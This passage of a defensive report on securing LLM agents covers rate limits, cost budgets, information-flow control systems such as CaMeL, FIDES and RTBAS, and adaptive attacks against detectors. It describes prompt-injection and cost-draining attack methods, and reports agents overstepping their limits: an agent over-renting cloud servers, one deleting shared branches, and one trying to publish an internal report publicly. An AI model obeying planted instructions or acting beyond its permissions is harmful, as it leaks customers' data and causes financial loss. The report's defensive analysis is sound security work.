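| Agents running in parallel | How fast the agents use up everything else | One agent can do damage alone |

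For the mail-order company, the most important limits are on records read and distinct recipients, because the attacker wants addresses. Answering one customer seldom requires more than a few dozen records, so a cap of fifty per ticket would rarely block legitimate work. The tool or the database has to do the counting, because the model's own count can't be trusted.

The company also has to decide whose actions to add together. A limit for each employee is natural in an ordinary application, but here the employee isn't the attacker, and an injected e-mail would use up her allowance. A limit for each ticket contains a single bad letter. A limit for each sender restrains someone who writes repeatedly, and one for the whole tool caps the total whoever is behind it. The security vendor Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each access key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and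 AI bills looking a bit high?*

If all senders share one bucket, a stranger can empty it on purpose and leave real customers without replies. Separate buckets for each sender prevent this but don't cap the total. The company therefore needs both kinds, with the shared limit set well above normal traffic.

### Circuit breakers and delays

A bucket keeps refilling, so a steered assistant can send ten e-mails an hour until somebody intervenes. A circuit breaker stops the work when a measurement crosses a threshold, and keeps it stopped until a person restarts it. The company might suspend a ticket after three refused tool calls, because honest letters rarely cause any. David C suggests watching for such refusals as an early warning. The company might also suspend all outgoing mail if the assistant writes to an unusual number of new addresses within an hour.

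When a circuit breaker shuts down the whole application, a false alarm stops all work, and an attacker may trip the breaker deliberately. It is better to stop one ticket first, then one tool, and the whole application only as a last resort.

The program can delay actions that can't be reversed, such as an e-mail to a stranger or a payment to an account that the attacker empties the same day. Suppose every e-mail stays in an outbox for *d* hours, and the employee who notices the misuse cancels whatever is still there. Then only e-mails that the assistant wrote more than *d* hours earlier have left, so the bound falls to *b* + *r*(*T* − *d*). A one-hour delay lowers it from 35 e-mails to 25. A delay longer than the three hours it takes to notice the misuse would stop every e-mail.

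Most customers asking about a parcel can wait an hour for an answer, but someone correcting a delivery address needs a reply before the van leaves. The company might therefore delay only messages that contain several customers' records or go to a new recipient address.

### Attacks that run up the bill

An attacker may also simply want to run up usage, because model providers charge by the token. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled" use of a model. The result may be a service too busy for its customers, a rival model trained on the answers, or a ruinous bill, which OWASP calls denial of wallet. OWASP's recommendations include caps on input size, quotas for each source of requests, timeouts, and limits on both queued and total actions. The risk was tenth in the 2025 list and is sixth in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's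 *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

An attacker doesn't have to flood the application to do this. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied malicious tools that an agent already has permission to use. Such a tool returns a long, plausible page of results and adds that more follow on the next page. The agent program keeps each page in the model's input, and the provider charges for the whole input again at every later call. If the first input has *s* tokens and each result adds *a*, then *N* calls process

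*Ns* + *aN*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens of input. With *s* = 1,000 and *a* = 700, ten calls process 41,500 tokens and twenty process 153,000, so twice as many calls cost almost four times as much.

Across 243 runs on six model families, the total input reached as much as 14,293 times the size of the first call's input. That ratio is probably so high because the sessions opened with prompts of two to ten tokens. Costs are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one. That is a small sum for one session, but a thousand such sessions a day would cost $3,400.

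Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious tool server that led agents through long chains of calls while still letting them finish the task. The cost of a query rose by a factor of up to 658, and an employee who checked only the answer would have seen nothing wrong. That figure is a maximum from an attack designed to raise costs. Zhang and colleagues' *Clawdrain* (2026) used a malicious add-on for the agent program OpenClaw and raised token use by a factor of six to seven.

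An agent can call a tool too many times even when the tool's description is truthful. In one test in *OverServe* (2026), an agent running on the model Qwen had a tool for checking the status of some records, and the tool's description correctly said that updates continued in the background. When the records didn't change, the agent finished in 5 calls. When they kept changing, it made 40 calls in every run, 36 of them status checks. Only its 40-turn limit stopped it, and a detector for injected instructions would have found nothing.

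### Runaway agents and late invoices

Agents also overspend with no attacker involved. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks. Because the search targeted overruns, the cases show that the problem recurs in independent projects but not how common it is.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeated the set-up several times, duplicating everything. The owner found out a day later, when Amazon charged his card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Other users estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

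A spending alert would have come late, because Amazon's budget alerts use billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. Amazon's activity log records server starts within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on those events, along with account rules that forbid large servers. In the bound, alerting on server starts instead of spending reduces *T* from a day to minutes, and forbidding large servers reduces *m*.

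Small automatic payments can hide runaway spending when nothing limits their number. The journalist Reed Albergotti left OpenAI's Codex running on a computer at home while he travelled, and it got stuck reviewing the same data. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) reports that OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, more than twenty times on some days, until the total was just under $500. He had never limited the number of top-ups.

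### Budgets that stop the next call

A budget works best if the program checks it before each model call. The program estimates the call's maximum cost, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if too little is left. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use. In Khan's tests with a single agent, a four-line Python counter never exceeded its limit in 30 runs, the same result as his much more elaborate library.

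Budgets are harder to enforce when agents run in parallel. Suppose two agents share a budget with one dollar left. Both read the counter before either updates it, and both start a call that costs 80 cents. With an unprotected counter, parallel agents exceeded the budget in all 30 of Khan's runs. They never did with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and change the counter. The bucket for e-mails needs a lock for the same reason.

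The estimates may also miss the hidden reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning, but the usual cap on answer length may not cover it. Khan therefore treats his method as a second layer for such models, behind the provider's settings for how much a model may reason.

Fixed limits also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tried a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool use on 60 ordinary jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted every one. In another test, an agent with a fixed budget of 10 cents finished 13 of 24 jobs. It finished 22 under a second policy, which also started at 10 cents but released a little more each time ordinary code confirmed that the job had reached a milestone, up to 16 cents in total. Some of that gain must come from the larger budget, but the experiment didn't include a fixed limit of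 16 cents, so we can't tell how much. Tying extra money to verified progress is still sensible, because a malicious tool can request another page but can't fake a milestone that the company's own program checks.

Another remedy is to replace old tool results with short summaries, which makes each step cheaper. When later steps needed those results, agents given summaries finished 10 or 11 of 12 jobs, depending on the provider. They finished only 2 when the program deleted the old results instead.

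Several parties can set such limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that model providers cap each account, the company divides that allowance among its applications, and users may lower the limit for a single task but never raise it. The program that runs the agent then applies the strictest limit.

### Repeated attempts

Limits also restrict how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

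1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A filter that stops 95% of attacks is a weak defence against someone who can try without limit. To keep the attacker's chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of them.

A rate limit alone only delays this. An attacker limited to five e-mails a day still reaches a hundred attempts in twenty days. The chance of success stays low only if something stops the attempts, such as a breaker that blocks a sender after five suspicious e-mails, which would hold it at 23%. But the breaker can count only recorded failures, and an injection that the model ignores may leave no record, unlike a refused tool call.

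Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the danger if an attacker keeps repeating a wording that the model reliably ignores, and understates it if he learns from each reply. The median successful attack in *SecPO* used 29 queries, which would take six days at five e-mails a day. But if the attacker can find out which model the company uses, he can practise on it through his own account, where the company's limits don't apply, and then e-mail the company only once.

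### Attacks that fit inside the limit

An attacker may need only one action, such as e-mailing out the whole customer table, and a limit on the number of e-mails won't prevent that. Size limits help here, such as fifty records per ticket or fifty euros per refund, with a delay or a person's approval required for anything larger. None of these limits helps if a single record is itself the secret.

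Patient attackers stay below the threshold. Someone who obtains one false refund of fifty euros a day takes 1,500 euros in a month, but each refund looks like an ordinary customer-service expense. A monthly quota for each customer would stop him, as would comparing refunds with the carrier's records. In general, the defence against slow attacks is to limit totals. Zhang and colleagues constructed an attack that added 9,999 tokens to the input at each step, just under the 10,000 that would have triggered their check for sudden growth. The cap on total input size stopped it at the third step, after it had spent about 10 cents. They designed both the attacks and the limits and tested them offline, so an outsider might find a gap that they missed.

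If the company limits each sender, the attacker can open twenty free e-mail accounts and get twenty times the allowance. The shared limit on the tool still caps the total. The company can also make identities harder to obtain, for instance by applying the limit per paid order instead of per e-mail address.

Planted text is the hardest attack to stop with a limit. An attacker can hide instructions on a popular web page that thousands of agents at different companies will read. If 10,000 agents read them and 5% obey, the attack succeeds about 500 times, but each company sees only one odd action, which is far below its limits. Only someone who sees many customers' traffic, such as the agent's provider, can detect that many agents have suddenly started contacting the same unfamiliar address. This check also fails if the attacker uses a different address for each victim.

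No published study appears to isolate how much rate limits reduce the harm from prompt injection. The experiments with budgets concern cost, and the usual injection benchmarks record whether an attack succeeded in a test case, not how often it could have repeated the theft. The bound follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment, but a company has to measure *T* by planting a harmless fake attack and timing how long its staff take to notice.

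It also has to choose *r*, which depends mostly on how many honest customers write in. If forty people an hour write in on the Monday after Christmas, the limit has to allow forty replies an hour, and an attacker whose letter arrives that morning can use any of those replies that customers don't.

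## Tying permissions to where the data came from

Access control can't distinguish an honest refund from a fraudulent one when both produce the same call. Progent, for example, checks a call's arguments but, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, doesn't track which data they came from. The third view of where the dependable defence lies is that developers have to build applications that record where data came from. For a refund, that record would show whether the word "lost" came from the carrier or from a customer's e-mail.

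Tying permissions to where the data came from is called information-flow control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding it on top of least privilege. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces current information-flow control systems for agents back to work from the 1970s.

### Denning's labels and Biba's rule

In 1976 Dorothy Denning described a system in which every piece of data has a label, the labels are ordered, and information may move only in the permitted direction, for example from public to secret but not back. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label at least as strict as both of the original labels.

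A label can also be a list of permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for combining two such lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of anything derived from both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose the company's staff and Ann may read Ann's order, and the staff and Bob may read Bob's. Then only the staff may read a table that combines the two orders, or the orders of fifty customers. A prompt injection might still make the assistant compile the table, but a mail tool that checks labels won't send it to a stranger.

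Kenneth Biba applied similar reasoning to integrity in 1977. In his model, a program that reads data of lower integrity drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its own level. Suppose the company has two levels, trusted and untrusted, and requires the trusted level for refunds and outgoing mail. The assistant starts as trusted because it has read only the developer's rules and the employee's request. Once it opens a stranger's e-mail, it becomes untrusted and may no longer authorise a refund or a message. This works even if nobody detects the hidden paragraph. The rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the text's author is a finer version, with a level for each person.

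Applied literally, Biba's rule also stops the assistant from answering customers' mail, because nearly all of it comes from strangers. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with an agent running on GPT-4o. When a policy checked a single label covering the whole conversation, the agent completed 37.5% of ordinary banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. The completion rate for travel tasks barely fell, because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text.

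Newer designs therefore try to keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions, so that this model can stay trusted.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the employee's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

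Suppose the employee wants a summary of the latest e-mail. The controller fetches the e-mail, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model outputs a request to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs a request to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the employee. The privileged model has the tools but never receives the text of the e-mail or the summary, so instructions in them can't affect its actions.

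The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model if the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "late", "damaged" or "lost", because software can check that the answer is exactly one of those values.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

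It also has a flaw that he learned of two years later. The privileged model can use a variable as the recipient's address in a message without seeing the variable's value. If the quarantined model has to find that address in an e-mail, the e-mail's author can make it return a different one.

### CaMeL's program and its labels

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this flaw by recording where every variable came from. Suppose the employee types: "The last e-mail is about a late order. Send the writer the order's delivery date. The order number and reply address are in the message."

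The privileged model first turns this request into a program, before any part of the system has opened the e-mail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. For this request it might be:

```
mail    = get_last_email()
number  = query_quarantined_llm("Find the order number", mail,
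                                output_schema=OrderNumber)
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the reply address", mail,
                                output_schema=EmailStr)
order   = find_order(number)
send_mail(to=address, body=order.delivery_date)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the second and third lines, the quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns values of the required form. The interpreter labels each value with its source and its permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to the employee.

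Suppose the e-mail contains the hidden instruction to fetch fifty orders. This attack fails because the program has no step that fetches fifty orders, and the quarantined model can't add one.

A better attack uses the steps already in the program. The hidden paragraph instructs the quarantined model to return Bob's order number and the address `eve@attacker.example`. Both have the right form, so the schema accepts them, and `find_order` returns Bob's order. With two models but no labels, Eve would receive Bob's delivery date. In CaMeL, the label on the order allows only Bob and the staff to read it, so the interpreter blocks the message to Eve when the program reaches `send_mail`.

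The attack stops there only if the company has written that policy rather than a weaker one that allows any existing customer as a recipient.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its developers' threat model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence.

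CaMeL also needs more detailed tool documentation than an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent can call `find_order` and find the delivery date in the result, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write `order.delivery_date` before seeing any result, so the tool's description must list the result's fields. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add such descriptions for every tool in its two benchmarks, and describes this as a modest, one-time job.

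Policies take more ongoing effort because, as CaMeL's developers acknowledge, users have to write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. Even so, he considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

This design also helps protect privacy. The privileged model never receives the e-mails or the orders, so its provider doesn't either. A smaller model on the company's own computers may be good enough to read them.

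### FIDES and RTBAS

Writing a program in advance works well when the steps of a request are known. It is harder for a request like "Sort out this complaint", where the right steps depend on what the complaint says. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, and RTBAS, from Carnegie Mellon University, keep the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing earlier results.

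FIDES labels every message, tool result, argument and variable for both integrity and confidentiality. Each field of a tool result can have its own label, so the date of an e-mail may be trusted while its body isn't. If a field would lower the label of the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Everything else is passed to the model as usual. A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call. One policy permits a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it. Another permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

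The model can query a quarantined model about a hidden variable and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES includes that form in the label because it limits how much information an attacker can pass through. A yes or no carries one bit, which can't contain an instruction. The assistant could therefore get a yes-or-no answer on whether a letter reports a lost parcel and still be allowed to act on it. An eight-digit order number carries about 27 bits, which is too little for a written instruction but enough to identify any order in the database.

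On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark's own checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them by hand. Their reasons included the policy permitting the action and the attack only altering text. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's injections use. A company has to guess which fields an attacker will use, so its labels will probably be worse.

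With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 41.0% and 59.0% of ordinary tasks, depending on the environment, while the unprotected agent completed between 70.0% and 98.8%. Part of the loss came from the model's difficulty with variables. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent. The tested version didn't include the restricted answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they work.

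*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the conversation so far into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener decides which regions the next action needs. RTBAS combines the labels of those regions and hides from the model everything with a stricter label. It then checks each proposed tool call against the combined label and asks the user to confirm any call that would break the policy.

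The screener's mistakes don't break the policy, even though it is itself a model and an injection can affect its output. If an injection makes it pass on a stranger's text as relevant, the text keeps its untrusted label, and a sensitive call then needs the user's approval. If the screener wrongly leaves something out, the model never receives it. One of the two screeners that Zhong and colleagues built was right only 81% of the time in an offline test, but its mistakes led to extra questions and unfinished tasks without weakening security.

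RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, the agents completed 7.4% to 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, depending on the screener. The loss was much larger on Slack, where completion fell to 33% with one screener and 22% with the other, because many of those tasks require the agent to act on website content. Every call that needed approval was rejected in the experiment, so the agents would have completed more tasks with a user who approved the harmless ones. With a second model as screener, the average banking task took 9.7 seconds, up from 4.4, and cost about twice as much.

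| | CaMeL | FIDES | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a label | Each value in the program | Messages, fields of tool results, arguments and variables | Regions of the conversation |
| What the planning model sees | Only the user's request | Everything except data that would lower its label | The regions a screener selects, and others with labels no stricter |
| When the check happens | Before each tool call | Before each tool call | Labels combined before each step, then checked before each tool call |
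| If the check fails | Refuses or asks the user | Blocks the call and informs the model | Asks the user |

### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company can get much of this protection without tracking labels if its agent has only a few jobs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agent for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They describe six ways to build a more limited agent. In each, untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

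| Pattern | How it works | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A chatbot shows a customer the link to her last order | The agent can do nothing that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Read today's calendar, then mail it to the manager | An injection in the calendar can rewrite the body of the mail |
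| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the program combines with the others | Decide for each file whether it is an invoice, then mail the invoices to the accounts department | A hostile file can pass itself off as an invoice |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables | Find an address in a letter and write to it | The address can be false |
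| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | CaMeL | Text that passes through the program can be false |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Turn a request for a car quote into a database search, then answer from the results alone | The request still shapes the search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the first and last patterns for a customer-service chatbot. They suggest the second, fourth and fifth for an e-mail and calendar assistant, because it has to combine several tools. The two functions the company created for Ann's ticket don't fit any row exactly, because they limit what the tools can do but still let the model read her letter.

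### Two agents in OpenClaw

In a March 2026 study from the security company Trend Micro, *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured how much the separation itself contributes. They split an e-mail assistant on the OpenClaw platform into two agents: a reader that opened the mail and could only store a summary, and an actor that could send mail but saw only the summary. In the full version, the summary had to be JSON with fields for the sender, subject, main content and requested actions.

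The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest with 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao removed failures and duplicates, then tried the remaining 22,899 attacks on a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and Cheng and Tsao ran those against each version of the defence.

| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
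| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free text | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

The first row is 100% only because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already worked on that agent. Almost any change to the agent would make some of them fail, so the table exaggerates how much each defence adds. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, because both defences were tested on attacks selected against a different design. In that comparison, separating the agents accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks.

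The zero in the last row is weaker evidence. None of the 649 attacks was designed to survive a summary and a handover to another agent, as Cheng and Tsao acknowledge. Injected content still got into the reader's summary in 63.7% of cases. A filter flagged suspicious summaries but let them all through so that it wouldn't affect the count. The actor, the agent that could send mail, therefore often read the attacker's material, but it never acted on it. Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural. That is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending mail, but the actor's safety depended partly on how GPT-5 mini responded to the summaries. Willison's design would have shown the actor only a variable. Cheng and Tsao also don't report how much ordinary work the two agents completed.

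### Wrong labels and pasted letters

Someone has to attach the first label, and every later check relies on it. Suppose a company's orders table includes delivery notes written by customers. If a developer labels the whole table as the company's own data, an instruction in a delivery note enters the system as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label has the same result.

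Data can also lose its label when it passes from one tool to another. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. If an agent sends the user a private message and reads it back, the private data is now labelled public.

Some labels are easier to get right. Mail servers, for instance, can authenticate a sender's address, although they can't establish whether the message itself is trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a valid signature, such as one on a tool's documentation, could justify a more trusting label.

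All these systems normally treat the user's own words as trusted. Willison pointed out in 2023 that this fails if somebody tricks the user into pasting hostile text. For example, an employee might copy a customer's letter into the chat and add "please deal with this". If the letter contained an attacker's instructions, CaMeL's privileged model would write its program from a request that included them. A similar problem occurred with RTBAS in one AgentDojo case, where text labelled as the user's contained a possible injection that the system didn't track. A separate box for pasted documents, with its contents always labelled untrusted, would help if employees remembered to use it.

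### Leaks through the choice of steps

Labels follow data from one variable to the next, but a program can also reveal data through the actions it takes. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to look up an order and open a supplier's web page only if the order includes medicine. The request to the supplier contains nothing private, so it passes the check. But if the supplier knows which order the assistant is working on, the visit reveals that the customer bought medicine.

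One visit reveals one bit, but a series of such choices can reveal a whole number. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES prevents only direct flows of data. To stop indirect flows too, it would have to block nearly every call visible to outsiders after the agent reads something secret, which they consider too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that protection against direct flows alone is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because control can then leak data efficiently.

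CaMeL has the same weakness. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger. But an attacker can't add a branch to CaMeL's program, so they have to find a task whose program already contains a branch they can use.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for indirect influence of this kind in the records of an agent's run. On 400 test scenarios it scored 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, while FIDES's method scored 0.522. NeuroTaint's developers wrote the scenarios to include the flows their tool targets, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The tool works after the run has ended, so it can help with an investigation but can't stop a message from being sent.

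### False values in permitted fields

A value can be false even when its label correctly shows where it came from. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three e-mails and sends the result to a colleague. One e-mail contains an instruction that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. The recipient is correct and the plan is unchanged, so the colleague receives an empty message. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any e-mail from outside. CaMeL's developers explicitly leave such attacks out of scope.

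Refunds raise the same problem when the carrier has no record. If a vase arrived broken, the customer's letter is the only evidence. Honest and dishonest letters get the same label, so somebody still has to decide whether to believe the customer.

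## Relying also on the model, on filters and on human approval

The fourth view of where the dependable defence lies starts from decisions such as whether to believe the customer with the broken vase. Its supporters accept external controls but argue that something able to understand text must also check what an agent reads and does, whether that is the agent's own model, a second model or a person.

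### Decisions that depend on meaning

External controls compare actions with predefined rules, so if the assistant summarises a furious complaint as praise, the summary passes every check. Only a reader who compares the summary with the complaint would notice the error.

Developers also can't write a rule for every task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. It also describes cases where the agent had permission to act but did the wrong thing. In one, a user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. An access check would allow this if the user had the right to delete them, because it doesn't test whether the deletion is what the user meant.

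In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rule blocking that site would also have stopped the attempt, but programmers use such sites for legitimate work.

The laboratories don't claim that models and filters are enough on their own. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic said it published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses marking and detection alongside FIDES, its system of provenance labels. This view therefore supports using several layers, and the disagreement is over how much applications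 can rely on the layers that read text.

### Training, marking and detection

In instruction-hierarchy training, developers rank the developer's rules first, then the user's requests, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as an e-mail. They train the model on conversations in which these conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. If the user asks for a summary and the e-mail asks for a password, they reward the model for giving the summary. The trained model tends to follow the ranking, but no software enforces it. In tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, known attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small model trained this way, still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

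The application marks text when it assembles the model's input. In spotlighting, it puts markers around text or alters it so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted passages, and it explains the difference in the system prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the input is the user's.

A detector is a separate model, often much smaller, that estimates whether a text contains an injection. Developers usually train it on examples of attacks and of harmless text. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program withholds the text or warns the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless letters. If customers send 1,000 harmless letters a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks ten of them, and somebody has to retrieve those.

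MELON, another detection method, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the employee's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the tool results probably caused the call, rather than the employee's request.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the others to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. Developers had tested most of them on fixed lists of attacks, often with attack success rates near zero.

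In each of these attacks, the attacker repeatedly writes several candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. In some tests, a program did this by search or by training another model to write attacks. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online contest.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had beaten spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search beat both over 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model that Chen and colleagues trained to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% against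 one who did.

Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes, for example a claim that company policy requires an extra step. A stricter detector would also have blocked many honest letters, because they contain such sentences too. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing time and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would seldom get. The results therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary malicious e-mail works. However, the people in the contest, who had less feedback than the programs, collectively succeeded in all the scenarios selected for comparison, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated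 attacks.

One of the experiments resembles the case of the false summary. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text being checked, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attackers wrote text that passed this check and still made the protected model do a different task, such as detecting spam when it should have judged the sentiment of messages. The model did the attackers' task with over 80% accuracy. No tool call was involved, so a reference monitor would have had nothing to check.

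### How resistance changes over many attempts

Newer models are much harder to steer, but attackers can try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding environments, but Anthropic's separate figures for coding are 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model reasons at length before it acts.

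Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives newer figures from two tests. One is Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, which draws on 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The other uses an automated attacker against 40 coding scenarios. The last column of the table shows what the success rate would be if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success.

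| Test and model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Indirect injections, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Indirect injections, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Coding scenarios, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% in 200 | 67% |

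The measured rates are lower because the scenarios differ. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 58 succeeded in those 13, while none of the 200 attempts in each of the other 27 did. A company can't infer its own risk from the average because it doesn't know which group its application resembles.

Opus 5's 32.5% in the coding test can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 10.0%, because the attacker changed between the two tests. Against the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of the 40 scenarios (57.5%). The older Gray Swan benchmark allows a closer comparison over time. For that benchmark, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives attack success rates of 0.6% at one attempt and 4.8% at a hundred, though the two versions of the test may not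 match exactly.

These tests are harsher than real attacks in some ways and milder in others. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the application they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. But the benchmark of indirect injections draws on a fixed collection, so the attacks don't adapt when they fail. The benchmark also tests Claude models without extra safeguards, but tests the publicly available versions of other companies' models with whatever safeguards they include.

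Resistance also varies with the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In July, the automated attacker beat Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios with a graphical interface.

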